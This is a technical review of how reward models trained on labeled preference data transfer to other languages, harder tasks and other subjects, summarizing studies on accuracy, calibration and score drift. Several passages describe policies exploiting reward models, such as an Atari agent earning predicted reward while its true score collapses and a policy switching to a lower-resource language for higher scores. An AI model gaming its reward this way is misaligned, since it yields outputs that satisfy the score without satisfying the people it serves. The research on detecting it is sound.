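# Transferring Reward Models to Domains Without Preference Data

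## Reward models, domains and the missing preference labels

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score meant to predict how much people would prefer that response. Developers use these scores to train and steer language models. They usually build the reward model from human comparisons, in which annotators read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Such comparisons are plentiful for everyday questions in English but scarce for most other languages, specialist subjects, and long or difficult work. Researchers therefore train reward models where labels exist and use them where labels are missing, which raises the question of when the scores still predict people's preferences in the new domain.

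Reward models became prominent through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides the method into three steps: training a language model to follow instructions, collecting preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and optimizing the language model against the reward model's scores.

### From comparisons to a score

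Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt x, the response y⁺ that the annotator chose, and the response y⁻ that the annotator rejected. Developers typically build the reward model by adding a small linear layer to a pretrained language model. The layer turns the model's embedding of the prompt and response (its internal vector representation of them) into a single number, r(x, y).

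No annotator ever supplies that number. It comes out of the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which gives every item a hidden positive strength p. The probability that item i beats item j is p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r turns this into a function of score differences:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

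The loss on one pair is the negative logarithm of this probability, −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), and training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over all pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes that this is ordinary logistic regression on reward differences.

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, the probability σ(0.8) is about 0.69, and the loss is about 0.37. If the annotator had picked the other response, the probability would have been about 0.31 and the loss about 1.17. Training therefore still pushes the chosen response's score up relative to the rejected one's when the model ranks the pair correctly, but it pushes harder when the model ranks them wrongly.

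Now add 100 to both scores. They become 101.2 and 100.4, the difference is still 0.8, and the probability and loss do not move. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt: *From Approximation to Emergence* proves that adding any function c(x) of the prompt alone leaves every Bradley–Terry probability as it was. Comparisons within a prompt therefore fix how far apart two responses to that prompt should score, and nothing else. (In a real network the offsets are not completely arbitrary, because the same weights score every prompt. But the labels do not pin them down.)

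This matters when someone compares scores across prompts. Lambert works through a table of five prompts with four scored responses each. Taking the five highest scores overall, instead of the best response to each prompt, selects two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best response scores 0.6. Adding 0.5 to every score for the fifth prompt changes no preference probability and leaves the best response to each prompt the same, but at least three of the top five scores now come from that prompt. The same problem arises across domains. If a reward model averages 3 on Korean answers and 1 on English ones, that isn't evidence that the Korean answers are better.

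### How developers use the scores

In reinforcement learning, the language model in training (the policy, written π) generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The usual objective is

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the expectation runs over the policy's own responses and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model where it started. A larger β keeps it closer. A per-prompt constant drops out of this too, since the policy collects it whatever it writes.

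Best-of-n does not require training the policy. The developer samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Only the ranking matters, especially at the top, so one badly overrated response is enough to spoil the choice. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) also covers methods that use rewards to guide generation as it happens or to correct an output afterward.

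### Source and target domains

The source domain is the kind of data that has preference labels. The target domain is the kind of data on which developers will use the reward model, where labels are few or missing. The term "domain" is loose, and moving from source to target can mean at least three different kinds of shift.

One kind of transfer is from English to another language. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) uses English questions and answers from Reddit as the source and Korean ones as a target. Labels are missing here because annotators are scarce. *mR3* (2025), which trains multilingual reward models, describes a set of 140,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbot answers. The votes span 126 languages, but English makes up 52%, Polish 10%, Russian 7% and Chinese 5%, so the other 122 languages share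 roughly a quarter. HelpSteer3-Preference, another human-labeled collection, has about 40,000 pairs in 13 languages.

Reward models can also be transferred from short, simple work to long, complex work. Wu and Choudhury train on 10- to 100-word fragments of student arguments, such as a thesis or rebuttal, and test on whole essays of 200 to 600 words. Competent readers' time is scarce, and while they can mark a rebuttal in a minute, they have to follow the whole argument to mark an essay.

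The third is from one subject to another, such as from mathematics to law. In mathematics, developers can often do without annotators because, as Lambert notes, they can take a correct answer as the preferred response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. A legal memorandum has no answer key, so a lawyer has to read it, and on a hard enough question may not be able to tell which of two memoranda is better. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) treats people's inability to evaluate outputs consistently, for lack of expertise, money or scale, as a central problem of supervising capable AI systems. More money helps with the first two domains, but it helps less with work that nobody can judge reliably.

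Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs about $1, and sometimes more than $10, while a label from a strong AI model costs less than one cent. At those prices, labeling 20,000 pairs, the size of Wu and Choudhury's training set from a legal-advice forum, would cost $20,000 to $200,000 with people and less than $200 with a model. But AI labels move the transfer problem to the labeler, because a model labeling Korean essays or legal memoranda is also applying standards it acquired elsewhere. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias.

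### Covariate shift and concept shift

Two domains can differ in the material people judge or in how they judge it. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that predicts how students will answer, gives the standard definitions for an input X and a label Y. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. Under concept shift (or concept drift), P(Y|X) changes. For a reward model, X is a prompt with two responses and Y marks the response people prefer.

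Wu and Choudhury's Korean data are a cleaner case of covariate shift than would occur in real life. The Korean posts are machine translations of English ones, and each pair keeps the preference that English-speaking readers gave the original. The model's input text is therefore completely different, but the rule for judging it is the same by construction.

Under concept shift, the preference label changes even though the prompt and both responses stay the same. For example, a user asks whether a landlord may keep a deposit. One reply is short, friendly and confident, while the other cites the statute and lists three facts that would change the answer. Visitors to a forum may well prefer the first, and a panel of lawyers the second. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) observes that people's preferences may also drift over time, which can change the label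 in the same way.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, separate two sources of covariate shift. The prompts can come from a different distribution than the labeled prompts, and the responses can come from a different policy than the one that wrote the labeled responses. The second shift happens even when the domain stays the same, because reinforcement learning keeps changing the policy. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, wanted reward models that stay accurate on states the agent has never visited. They showed the consequence of inaccuracy in an Atari game, where a new agent trained against a frozen reward model earned more and more predicted reward while its actual game score collapsed.

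Covariate shift is more tractable than concept shift. Error bounds exist for it under conditions on how far apart the domains are, but concept shift has no general remedy of that kind. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest type of shift for any system that learns from examples, because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels. Handling it requires further learning, possibly from new labeled examples. Unlabeled text alone is not enough, because the two replies about the deposit read the same whether forum visitors or lawyers will judge them.

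Real transfers usually mix both shifts. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) allows its domains to differ in "style, topic, or implicit preference criteria", the last of which is concept shift. Wu and Choudhury assume that human preferences convey concepts that hold across domains, which in effect assumes that concept shift is small. This is reasonable for many pairs of domains, but their translated data cannot test it because the translations keep the English readers' judgments.

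### What developers may know about the target

The methods open to a developer depend on what the target domain supplies.

The target domain may supply no data at all. Le and colleagues define this zero-shot case strictly, with no target examples used for training, generating labels or tuning the part of the model that outputs the reward. The developer can reuse the source-trained reward model as it stands or change the source training. One option is to keep the model's embeddings close to those of the pretrained model, on the theory that narrow training damages general knowledge. Another is to merge the reward model's weights with those of a model that already knows the target subject.

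More often there is unlabeled text. A hospital or a court has plenty of documents and questions on file even if nobody has ever compared two answers to them. In the setting of Karouzos and colleagues, the target domain supplies prompts and responses without preference annotations. That permits several further methods:

- continuing to train the language model on target text, so that the vocabulary and style are familiar;
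- training the reward model so that its embeddings of source and target text become hard to tell apart, which is Wu and Choudhury's approach;
- producing pseudo-labels, meaning preference labels that come from a model, and training on those.

Pseudo-labels look like target labels, but they reflect the assumption used to produce them. Karouzos and colleagues, for instance, always label a larger model's response as better than the dataset's original response.

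Finally, the developer may have a few real target labels, which can be used for fine-tuning or included in the prompt of a language model that acts as judge. They are also the only direct evidence on whether the standard of judgment has changed. But a few labels give only a rough estimate of accuracy. If a reward model is right on 60% of pairs, an estimate from 100 labeled pairs has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, compared with about 1.5 from 1,000 pairs.

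### Measuring a transfer

The basic measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Random guessing would give 50%. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the accuracy, so accuracies from different domains remain meaningful even when raw scores do not. But pairwise accuracy doesn't reflect the size of the gap between scores, and it gives little information about responses unlike those in the test pairs. Where people have graded single responses, as with the student essays, researchers report the correlation between grades and rewards. Correlation over essays on many topics also depends on the offsets between prompts, so it is a stricter test of the reward model than pairwise accuracy.

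An accuracy of 0.68 means little without something to hold it against. One comparison is the unadapted source model. The other is a target-trained model, which learns from real target labels and shows what transfer could at best be expected to match. The two together give the gap recovered:

gap recovered = (A_transfer − A_source) / (A_target-trained − A_source)

where each A is the model's accuracy (or correlation) on the target domain. Applied to results from Wu and Choudhury, it separates two gains that look alike.

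| Target | Measure | Source model | Transfer method | Target-trained model | Gap recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korean legal advice | Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 89% |
| Whole essays | Pearson correlation | 0.516 | 0.577 | 0.857 | 18% |

The recovery ratio can exceed 100%, because the target-trained model is a reference point and not an upper limit. On Korean science questions, the source model scores 0.57, the target-trained model 0.62, and Wu and Choudhury's method 0.63, so the method recovers 120% of the gap. With 1,000 test pairs, its one-point lead over the target-trained model is within sampling error. The ratio also depends on the choice of reference. On Thai legal advice, the source model scores 0.63, and the transfer method and the target-trained model both score 0.66, a full recovery. The recovery falls to a third if the reference is instead a model trained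 on source and target labels together, which scores 0.72.

When the source model scores the same as the target-trained one, the ratio's denominator is zero. This happens with Chinese translations of a forum for simple explanations, where both score 0.68. When the reference model barely differs from the baseline, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can be extreme. Le and colleagues report values of 1537.5% and −1315.4% for a version that measures a strong model's gain over the weaker model that labeled its training data. Such values can't be interpreted without the raw accuracies.

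Computing the gap recovered also requires enough target labels to train a model. Researchers can therefore measure it only in domains where they have labels and withhold them from the transfer method. A developer whose target domain lacks labels has to estimate from the results in those domains how well the method will work.

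## Reusing a reward model in another language

The simplest kind of transfer applies a reward model to a new language without further training. For example, a developer might take a language model pretrained on text in many languages, train it on English preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, and then use it to score Spanish responses to Spanish prompts.

The scores are meaningful in Spanish only if two assumptions hold. First, the base model must have learned both languages well enough to give a Spanish answer and its English translation similar embeddings, because training fits the final scoring layer to English embeddings only. Second, good answers must remain good when translated, so a good English summary should still be a good summary in Spanish. The first assumption can fail for a language with little text online. The second fails when readers of the other language want different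 things from an answer, which is a form of concept shift.

### Summaries in six languages, dialog in three

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) ran a thorough early test of the idea in *Reuse Your Rewards*. For summarization, they used human ratings of single summaries as good or bad, in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. For dialog, they used human comparisons of chat replies in English, Spanish and Russian. They trained a reward model for each language and task, then used each one to improve outputs in every language, including its own.

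For best-of-n, a language model wrote 64 candidates for each prompt. Wu and colleagues relied on reinforcement learning only for summaries, because it did little on the dialog data even with a native reward model. They measured success by win rate, which is how often a judge preferred output produced with the reward model to output from the same language model without one. A win rate of 50% means the reward model gave no improvement. Proficient speakers judged samples of the English and Spanish outputs, and the language models GPT-4 and PaLM-2-L judged outputs in all the languages. The automatic judges agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other (65% for PaLM-2-L on English summaries, against 63% between two people).

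Human judges mostly favored outputs that a foreign reward model had improved. For summaries after reinforcement learning, win rates ranged from 58.7% to 66.2%. The highest win rate was in dialog, where English replies picked by a Spanish reward model won 71.4% of the time. Spanish replies picked by an English reward model won only 52.0%. With 100 comparisons per pair of languages, the standard error is about 5 points, so the 71.4% is a real improvement, but the 52.0% could be due to chance.

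PaLM-2-L judged summaries for all 30 pairings of different source and target languages. With best-of-n, reward models trained in a language other than the target averaged a win rate of 58.8%. The six trained in the target language averaged 58.7%, so using a reward model from another language did not lower the win rate on average.

An alternative is to translate the preference data into the target language and train a new reward model on it. Wu and colleagues did this for the same 30 pairs and got 57.5%, slightly worse than direct transfer. It was also more work, since each target language needs its own reward model. Most of the difference comes from the pairs with English as the source, where direct transfer averaged 64.7% and translation 58.7%. Over the other 25 pairs, direct transfer's advantage was less than half a point, and with Russian as the source, translation did better (56.0% against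 53.8%). The experiment is good evidence that translating preferences is unnecessary, but only weak evidence that it makes results worse.

### Why a foreign reward model sometimes beats a native one

Surprisingly, the English reward model was better at picking summaries than the native one in all five of the other languages. In Turkish, for example, it beat a model trained on thousands of Turkish labels without having seen any. The table gives PaLM-2-L's win rates for best-of-n, and the last column averages the four remaining foreign models.

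| Target language | Native reward model | English reward model | Other foreign reward models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 52.3% | 56.4% | 50.0% |
| Spanish | 62.4% | 66.1% | 61.2% |
| Russian | 63.6% | 70.7% | 66.2% |
| Turkish | 60.4% | 67.2% | 62.1% |
| Vietnamese | 58.0% | 63.1% | 58.3% |

Wu and colleagues suggest that native reward models learn quirks of their own labels. For example, a Turkish reward model might learn to score summaries higher when they contain certain Turkish words. A language model could then raise its score by using those words without writing better summaries, which is a form of overoptimization. The English reward model has quirks too, but they involve English words that rarely appear in Turkish text.

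To test this, Wu and colleagues fitted a linear regression for each dataset that predicts a reward model's score from the words in the text, ignoring their order (a "bag-of-words" model). R², the share of the variation in scores that the regression explains, was 0.65 when reward models scored their own language and 0.63 when they scored a foreign one. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is tiny and could also mean that scores in a foreign language contain more noise, which no regression on words can fit. Wu and colleagues also found no clear relation between win rates and how far the language model had moved from its starting point, and concluded that they were not seeing overoptimization. That makes it harder to blame overoptimization for the native models' weaker results.

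A simpler explanation for the best-of-n result is that the English reward model was the best of the six. It also scored highest in English, with 55.5% against 46.5% to 52.9% for the other five. If native quirks were the main problem, they should have hurt the English model's results in English as well. English had 14,031 rated summaries for training, while no other language had more than 8,741, and Wu and colleagues add that the English annotation may be of higher quality.

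But this explanation fails for reinforcement learning. There, the Vietnamese reward model beat the native one in all five other languages, as judged by GPT-4, even though it did about as well on Vietnamese ratings as always guessing the more common label. Neither explanation accounts for both results.

Wu and colleagues also looked for something that would predict which pairs of languages work, but found nothing. Neither the amount of pretraining text nor the number of labels predicted success. Of 123 features of grammar and sound, four passed an uncorrected significance test at the 5% level, fewer than the six or so expected by chance. Even the ranking of source languages by the reward model's accuracy on target-language labels had a correlation of only 0.1 with their ranking by win rate. This weak correlation is a problem for most later studies of language transfer, which report little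 besides accuracy. In practice, a source language that works for one target usually works for others, and English is a decent default.

### English as the source

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, make a stronger case for English. They assembled 86,000 English preference pairs, machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained a separate reward model on each version. They then tested the models on translations of RewardBench, an English benchmark in which each prompt, about chat, safety or reasoning, has a better and a worse response. The table gives pairwise accuracy, averaged over the benchmark's categories, for two 3-billion-parameter base models.

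| Target language | Llama 3.2, translated labels | Llama 3.2, English labels | Qwen2.5, translated labels | Qwen2.5, English labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 75.0% | 79.3% | 75.5% | 78.1% |
| Italian | 73.0% | 79.0% | 75.8% | 79.0% |
| Korean | 67.3% | 71.6% | 68.5% | 72.8% |
| Chinese | 65.6% | 70.2% | 69.4% | 72.2% |

English labels have the higher average in every comparison, but the Chinese averages combine two large and opposite effects. On ordinary chat, the Llama model with English labels scored 54.7%, barely above chance, while the one with Chinese labels scored 68.7%. On reasoning, the model with English labels scored 79.3% and the one with Chinese labels scored 52.6%. Qwen2.5 shows the same pattern. A developer who used these averages to choose a reward model for a Chinese chat assistant would have picked the one with English labels, which is worse at chat.

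The comparison also favors English less than it appears to. The Chinese preference data was machine-translated from English, so both reward models learned the same judgments, but the Chinese one learned them from text damaged by translation. Neither model in this experiment was trained on judgments made by Chinese readers. The gap may be so wide in the reasoning category because it includes programming and mathematics, where a small translation error can ruin an example.

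Hong and colleagues prefer an explanation in terms of embeddings. They fed the same passage in five languages through a model, stacked the five final embeddings as rows of a matrix, and computed

f = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄ + σ₅)

where the σ's are the matrix's singular values in descending order. When f is near 1, the five embeddings have collapsed into nearly the same direction. Training on English labels left f closest to the value for the original base model, and training on Korean labels moved it furthest. They conclude that English training does the least damage to what the base model already knew. If so, transfer needs embeddings that are similar across languages but not too similar, since some of the differences carry useful information. The evidence is a correlation across a handful of models, though, and the damaged text could be what distorts the embeddings in the first place.

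Hong and colleagues also tested whether the reward model's accuracy leads to better answers. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote four responses to each of 10,000 translated prompts, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. They then trained the language model on those pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones without a reinforcement-learning loop. Training on labels from the English reward model raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by up to 9.3 points, with the largest gain in Spanish. In all four languages, these labels worked at least as well as those from the translated reward models.

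### How much accuracy the change of language costs

*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much worse reward models do in other languages than in English, which comparing two models on Korean text doesn't show. It translated RewardBench into 23 languages, with about 2,900 pairs in each, and tested three kinds of reward model. Classifiers output a score, like the models described so far. Implicit reward models are language models trained with DPO, whose probabilities serve as scores. Generative reward models are chat models that read both responses and name the better one.

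Generative models lost 3% on average when the language changed from English, while classifiers and implicit models lost more than 8%, and the worst of them lost over 13%. Their losses also varied more from language to language. The strongest classifier, built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 79.8% in Spanish and 64.0% in Hebrew, while GPT-4 Turbo stayed between 81.9% and 85.2% in every language. On chat prompts that classifier lost 20.8 points, which is consistent with the weak Chinese chat result from Hong and colleagues. Reasoning scores fell least, perhaps because the correctness of a calculation doesn't depend on the language.

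Some of this loss comes from the translations. When Gureja and colleagues replaced a weaker translation system with Google Translate, the accuracy of the same reward models rose by 1 to 3 points.

It also matters which part of the input changes language. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested an English reward model for summaries by translating the source text (the prompt), the summaries (the responses), or both into French, Spanish and German. They measured accuracy and calibration, which is how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Confidence is the Bradley–Terry probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred. To measure calibration, they sorted predictions into ten bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size.

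| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the prompt lowered accuracy by two points, and translating the responses lowered it by more than six. Calibration error also rose, because accuracy fell faster than confidence. A developer who discards pairs the reward model is unsure about would therefore still keep many wrong labels.

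In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted and replaced words in English text. Translation hurt performance about as much as altering 15% of the words. They conjecture that pretraining maps different languages into a shared space, so the reward model processes French like slightly odd English. Even completely scrambling the prompt hurt accuracy less than expected, so this reward model was judging summaries largely without using the text they summarized. That would explain why the prompt's language hardly matters, but it is more a flaw in the reward model than evidence that it transfers well. The result comes from one small model, and machine translation may have blurred the differences between the two summaries being compared.

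### Current models, and languages they barely know

Accuracy has risen a lot since 2024. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) ran M-RewardBench on Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a classifier built on a multilingual base model and trained only on English preference data. It averaged 88.2% over the 23 languages. In the 2024 comparison, the best classifier averaged 76.2%, and GPT-4 Turbo, then the best model of any kind, averaged 83.5%. A generative judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reached 90.8%, so the lead of generative models over classifiers has shrunk from about seven points to less than three. Transferred reward models are now good in absolute terms, but the new comparison includes no English score, so it doesn't show how much accuracy they still lose outside English.

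The average also covers only languages that Gureja and colleagues class as high- or mid-resource, meaning those with a fair amount of text. The Skywork model scores between 90% and 91.3% on German, French, Italian, Dutch, Spanish and Portuguese, and averages about 87% on the rest.

Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *RELIC*, took two open reward models that did well in Hindi and tested them in four lower-resource Indian languages, Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia. They translated three English preference datasets and corrected the translations by hand. Accuracy averaged 52.7% over the 24 combinations of language, dataset and model, and fell as low as 43.8% in Santali. For a prompt asking for lessons in hotwiring cars, the reward model scored the safe reply above the unsafe one in English and Hindi, but in Bodo it gave the unsafe reply −2.45 and the safe one −3.64. The assumption about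 embeddings failed here, as the embeddings of safe and unsafe replies in Santali overlapped almost entirely.

Their remedy is to put worked examples before the prompt. A retrieval model picks pairs of one good and one bad response from better-resourced Indian languages such as Hindi and Bengali, and the reward model then scores the new response. Random examples rarely helped. A retriever trained to find examples that separate good responses from bad ones raised the average to 65.0%. But training the retriever requires target-language responses labeled good or bad, so this is no longer transfer without target labels. The reward models that Ghosal and colleagues tested date from 2024, and newer base models may handle Bodo better, though a developer can't confirm this from a high score on M-RewardBench.

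### Scores that drift between languages

A reward model can rank responses accurately within each language and still give scores that aren't comparable across languages, because the Bradley–Terry loss does not constrain the offset between prompts. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four reward models and four prompted judges the same content in 23 languages, and found that languages with less text online got higher scores. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of web text and its average score was −0.81.

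Pairwise accuracy does not show whether a reward model gives higher scores in one language than in another. One Skywork reward model ranked 93% of English safety pairs correctly and 87% of Ukrainian ones. With the same cut-off for both languages, it accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. For a loaded question about why free speech leads to hate speech, it scored the better reply higher in both languages, but the worse reply scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, which was above the cut-off. Across all the reward models and test sets, acceptance rates differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points.

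Zhou and colleagues found that scores rise as the base model gives the words in a text lower probability. This accounts for part of the pattern, but the language still predicts the score after they control for that probability. So a developer can safely use a transferred reward model to choose among responses to one prompt in one language, but should not apply one global threshold to its scores. Reinforcement learning is risky if the policy can choose its language, since switching to a lower-resource one may earn a higher reward for the same content.

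Drift is worse for some languages than others. In Zhang and colleagues' data, average rewards for English and six other European languages differed by at most about 0.9 points, compared with a spread of about 6 within each language. Their training method also makes drift harmless when both responses are in the same language. For each prompt, the policy generated 64 responses. They then trained it with DPO, using the highest-scoring response as chosen and one about two standard deviations below the mean as rejected. The training uses only the order of the two responses, so any offset they share cancels.

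### When the policy does the transferring

Qwen3.6 judged the trained version of EuroLLM-9B, a European multilingual model, to be better than the original in all seven languages, with win rates of 53.8% to 58.4%. Having the reward model score fresh responses during training barely improved results on Danish tasks. Better output in a language is weaker evidence about the reward model than it seems, because policies also transfer improvements across languages.

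*GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) trained nine language models by reinforcement learning in each of 11 languages, without a learned reward model. A program checked whether each answer was correct, and correct answers could earn bonuses for format and for reasoning in a chosen language. This check applies the same standard in every language, so the reward did not need to transfer between languages. Training in one language still improved performance in others. On French tasks, training in Spanish alone came within a point of the 25.6-point gain from training in French.

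The same thing seems to have happened in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. They trained one version of EuroLLM-9B on English response pairs only, and others on pairs in each target language. On tests of comprehension, knowledge and reasoning, the English pairs raised scores in six other languages by an average of 0.4 points, and the target-language pairs raised them by 0.9. That advantage comes entirely from Italian, without which the English pairs are ahead, 0.6 to 0.3. So on those tests, the reward model's rankings of Danish or Dutch responses added little to what the English rankings had already supplied. Best-of-n is a cleaner test because it leaves the policy unchanged, which is a good reason to give the best-of-n results from 2024 more weight than their age would suggest.

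### What translated tests leave out

Almost every accuracy in this literature comes from a test made by translating the prompt and both responses and copying the label. Hong, Gureja, LeVine, Ghosal and their respective colleagues all used this method, as did *Lost in Translation* (2026), which extends a benchmark for models that handle images to 25 languages. The advantage is that every language gets the same questions, but the method assumes that translation doesn't change which response is better. If Indonesian readers would have picked the other response, a reward model that also picks it is marked wrong.

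Gureja and colleagues asked native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish to check the labels copied from English. The speakers agreed with 80% to 87% of the labels before the team cleaned up the data and 94% to 98% afterward. Most of the remaining disagreements arose when an annotator preferred a helpful but harmful reply to a harmless refusal. The team treated these as annotation errors and discussed them with the annotators. This is reasonable for testing safety as the English benchmark defines it, but one would expect cultures to differ on these very choices, and the procedure tends to remove such differences from the data. In a smaller check, the team found native speakers whose preferences reversed the English label, and they state that the benchmark does not test cultural preferences.

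The human win rates in *Reuse Your Rewards* are therefore unusually valuable, because speakers of the target language made the judgments. But they cover only English and Spanish, and mostly summaries, where tastes probably differ less than over advice on marriage or religion. Newer datasets come closer to providing the missing evidence. *MENLO* (2025) contains 6,423 preference pairs in 47 language varieties, in which people judged whether responses read like a native speaker's. Language models used as judges without further training still did worse than human annotators. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) tests reward models on cultural knowledge and norms in ten languages. But it treats each language as one culture, so it counts American and British preferences as English, and Saudi, Iraqi and Jordanian ones as Arabic.

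## Reusing a reward model on harder tasks and other subjects

A reward model trained on easy mathematics and used on hard mathematics, or on law, may lack the knowledge to tell a good answer from a bad one, even when the text is in a language it was trained on. It may also apply standards that suit only the subject where it learned them.

### Why easy examples might be enough

One reason to expect transfer is that checking an answer often takes less skill than finding it. Most people would need a while to factor 8,051, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that it equals 83 × 97. The steps in solving a hard problem may also be no harder than those in solving an easy one. A hard algebra problem might take 15 steps instead of 3, each an ordinary substitution or cancellation. A reward model that has learned to spot errors in such steps could then check solutions to problems it could not solve.

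The other reason is that pretraining exposes a large language model to text on advanced subjects before anyone trains it to judge answers. If its embeddings already separate correct answers from incorrect ones, the scoring layer only has to learn from the labels which difference to reward, and easy examples may work as well as hard ones for this. A reward model trained on English labels can work in Spanish for much the same reason.

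Both arguments have exceptions. To confirm that a legal memorandum has missed no relevant case, a reader has to search the case law again, which is much of the original work. And if the model learned little about a subject in pretraining, there is little knowledge for the labels to bring out.

### Easy and hard competition problems

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested the first argument in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* using MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty. They kept the solutions and answers for levels 1 to 3, but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. They used Llemma language models, which had 7 or 34 billion parameters and extra pretraining on mathematics.

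They trained two main kinds of reward model, neither of which uses preference pairs. An outcome reward model learns from whole solutions labeled by whether the final answer was right. It predicts correctness at every token, and its prediction at the last token is the score. A process reward model learns to predict whether each step is correct. Its labels came either from PRM800K, in which people marked individual steps, or from Math-Shepherd, in which a language model finishes the solution many times from a given step to measure how often it reaches the right answer.

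Sun and colleagues used the scores mainly for weighted voting. The language model writes many solutions to a problem, and each solution counts as a vote for its final answer, weighted by the reward model's score. Suppose three solutions arrive at 12 and score 0.2 each, while two arrive at 15 and score 0.8 each. Majority voting picks 12, but weighted voting picks 15, by 1.6 to 0.6. Majority voting is a natural baseline because it needs no reward model.

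Reward models trained only on easy problems outperformed majority voting, by a larger margin on hard problems than on easy ones. With 1,024 solutions per problem, the 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on a 500-problem test covering all five levels. A 7-billion-parameter reward model also improved the answers of the 34-billion-parameter language model, so a reward model can be smaller than the model it scores. Best-of-n did worse than weighted voting. Sun and colleagues suspect that the cause is overoptimization, which voting reduces by averaging over many scores.

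Reinforcement learning gave much weaker evidence of transfer to hard problems. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy when it started from each of two sets of worked solutions to easy problems.

| Worked solutions | Training stage | Easy problems | Hard problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRM800K | Before reinforcement learning | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| PRM800K | Easy problems, answer key only | 42.0% | 14.1% |
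| PRM800K | All problems, with reward model | 45.4% | 14.9% |
| MetaMath | Before reinforcement learning | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| MetaMath | Easy problems, answer key only | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| MetaMath | All problems, with reward model | 53.8% | 16.0% |

The best model scored 34.0% overall, one point above an earlier model whose training had covered all five levels. It solved 26 more test problems than its starting point, but about 23 of those were easy and 3 were hard. Compared with training on easy problems and an answer key, bringing in hard problems and the reward model led to about two more correct answers on the 260 hard test problems in each case, which could easily be chance. With DPO, adding the hard problems lowered accuracy on hard problems from 16.0% to 10.7%. The evidence for easy-to-hard transfer in this study therefore comes from the voting results.

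The same approach worked for programming. Sun and colleagues trained an outcome reward model on introductory problems and used it to pick the best of 16 programs for each harder problem. The 34-billion-parameter model solved 6.0% of interview-level problems when it wrote a single program by always choosing the most likely next token. Picking the best of 16 raised this to 10.7%. On 100 competition problems, the number solved rose from one to three.

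### Evidence from models that answer questions

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested the argument from pretraining. They measured

supervision gap recovered = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

where all three terms are accuracies on hard questions. Easy and Hard are the accuracies of a model that learned from easy or hard examples, and Unsupervised is the accuracy of the same model without any examples. This ratio resembles the gap recovered from the first section, but its baseline is a model with no examples at all. An unadapted source model, which recovers 0% by the earlier definition, could recover 100% here, so the two percentages are not comparable.

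The questions ranged from third-grade science to college physics and also included trivia and arithmetic word problems. Hase and colleagues sorted them into easy and hard by measures such as grade level, expert rating or the number of reasoning steps. Their main model, Llama 2 70B, usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap, in most cases from only eight or ten examples in the prompt. Ten examples of high-school chemistry can't teach a model college chemistry, so Hase and colleagues conclude that the examples bring out knowledge the model already has.

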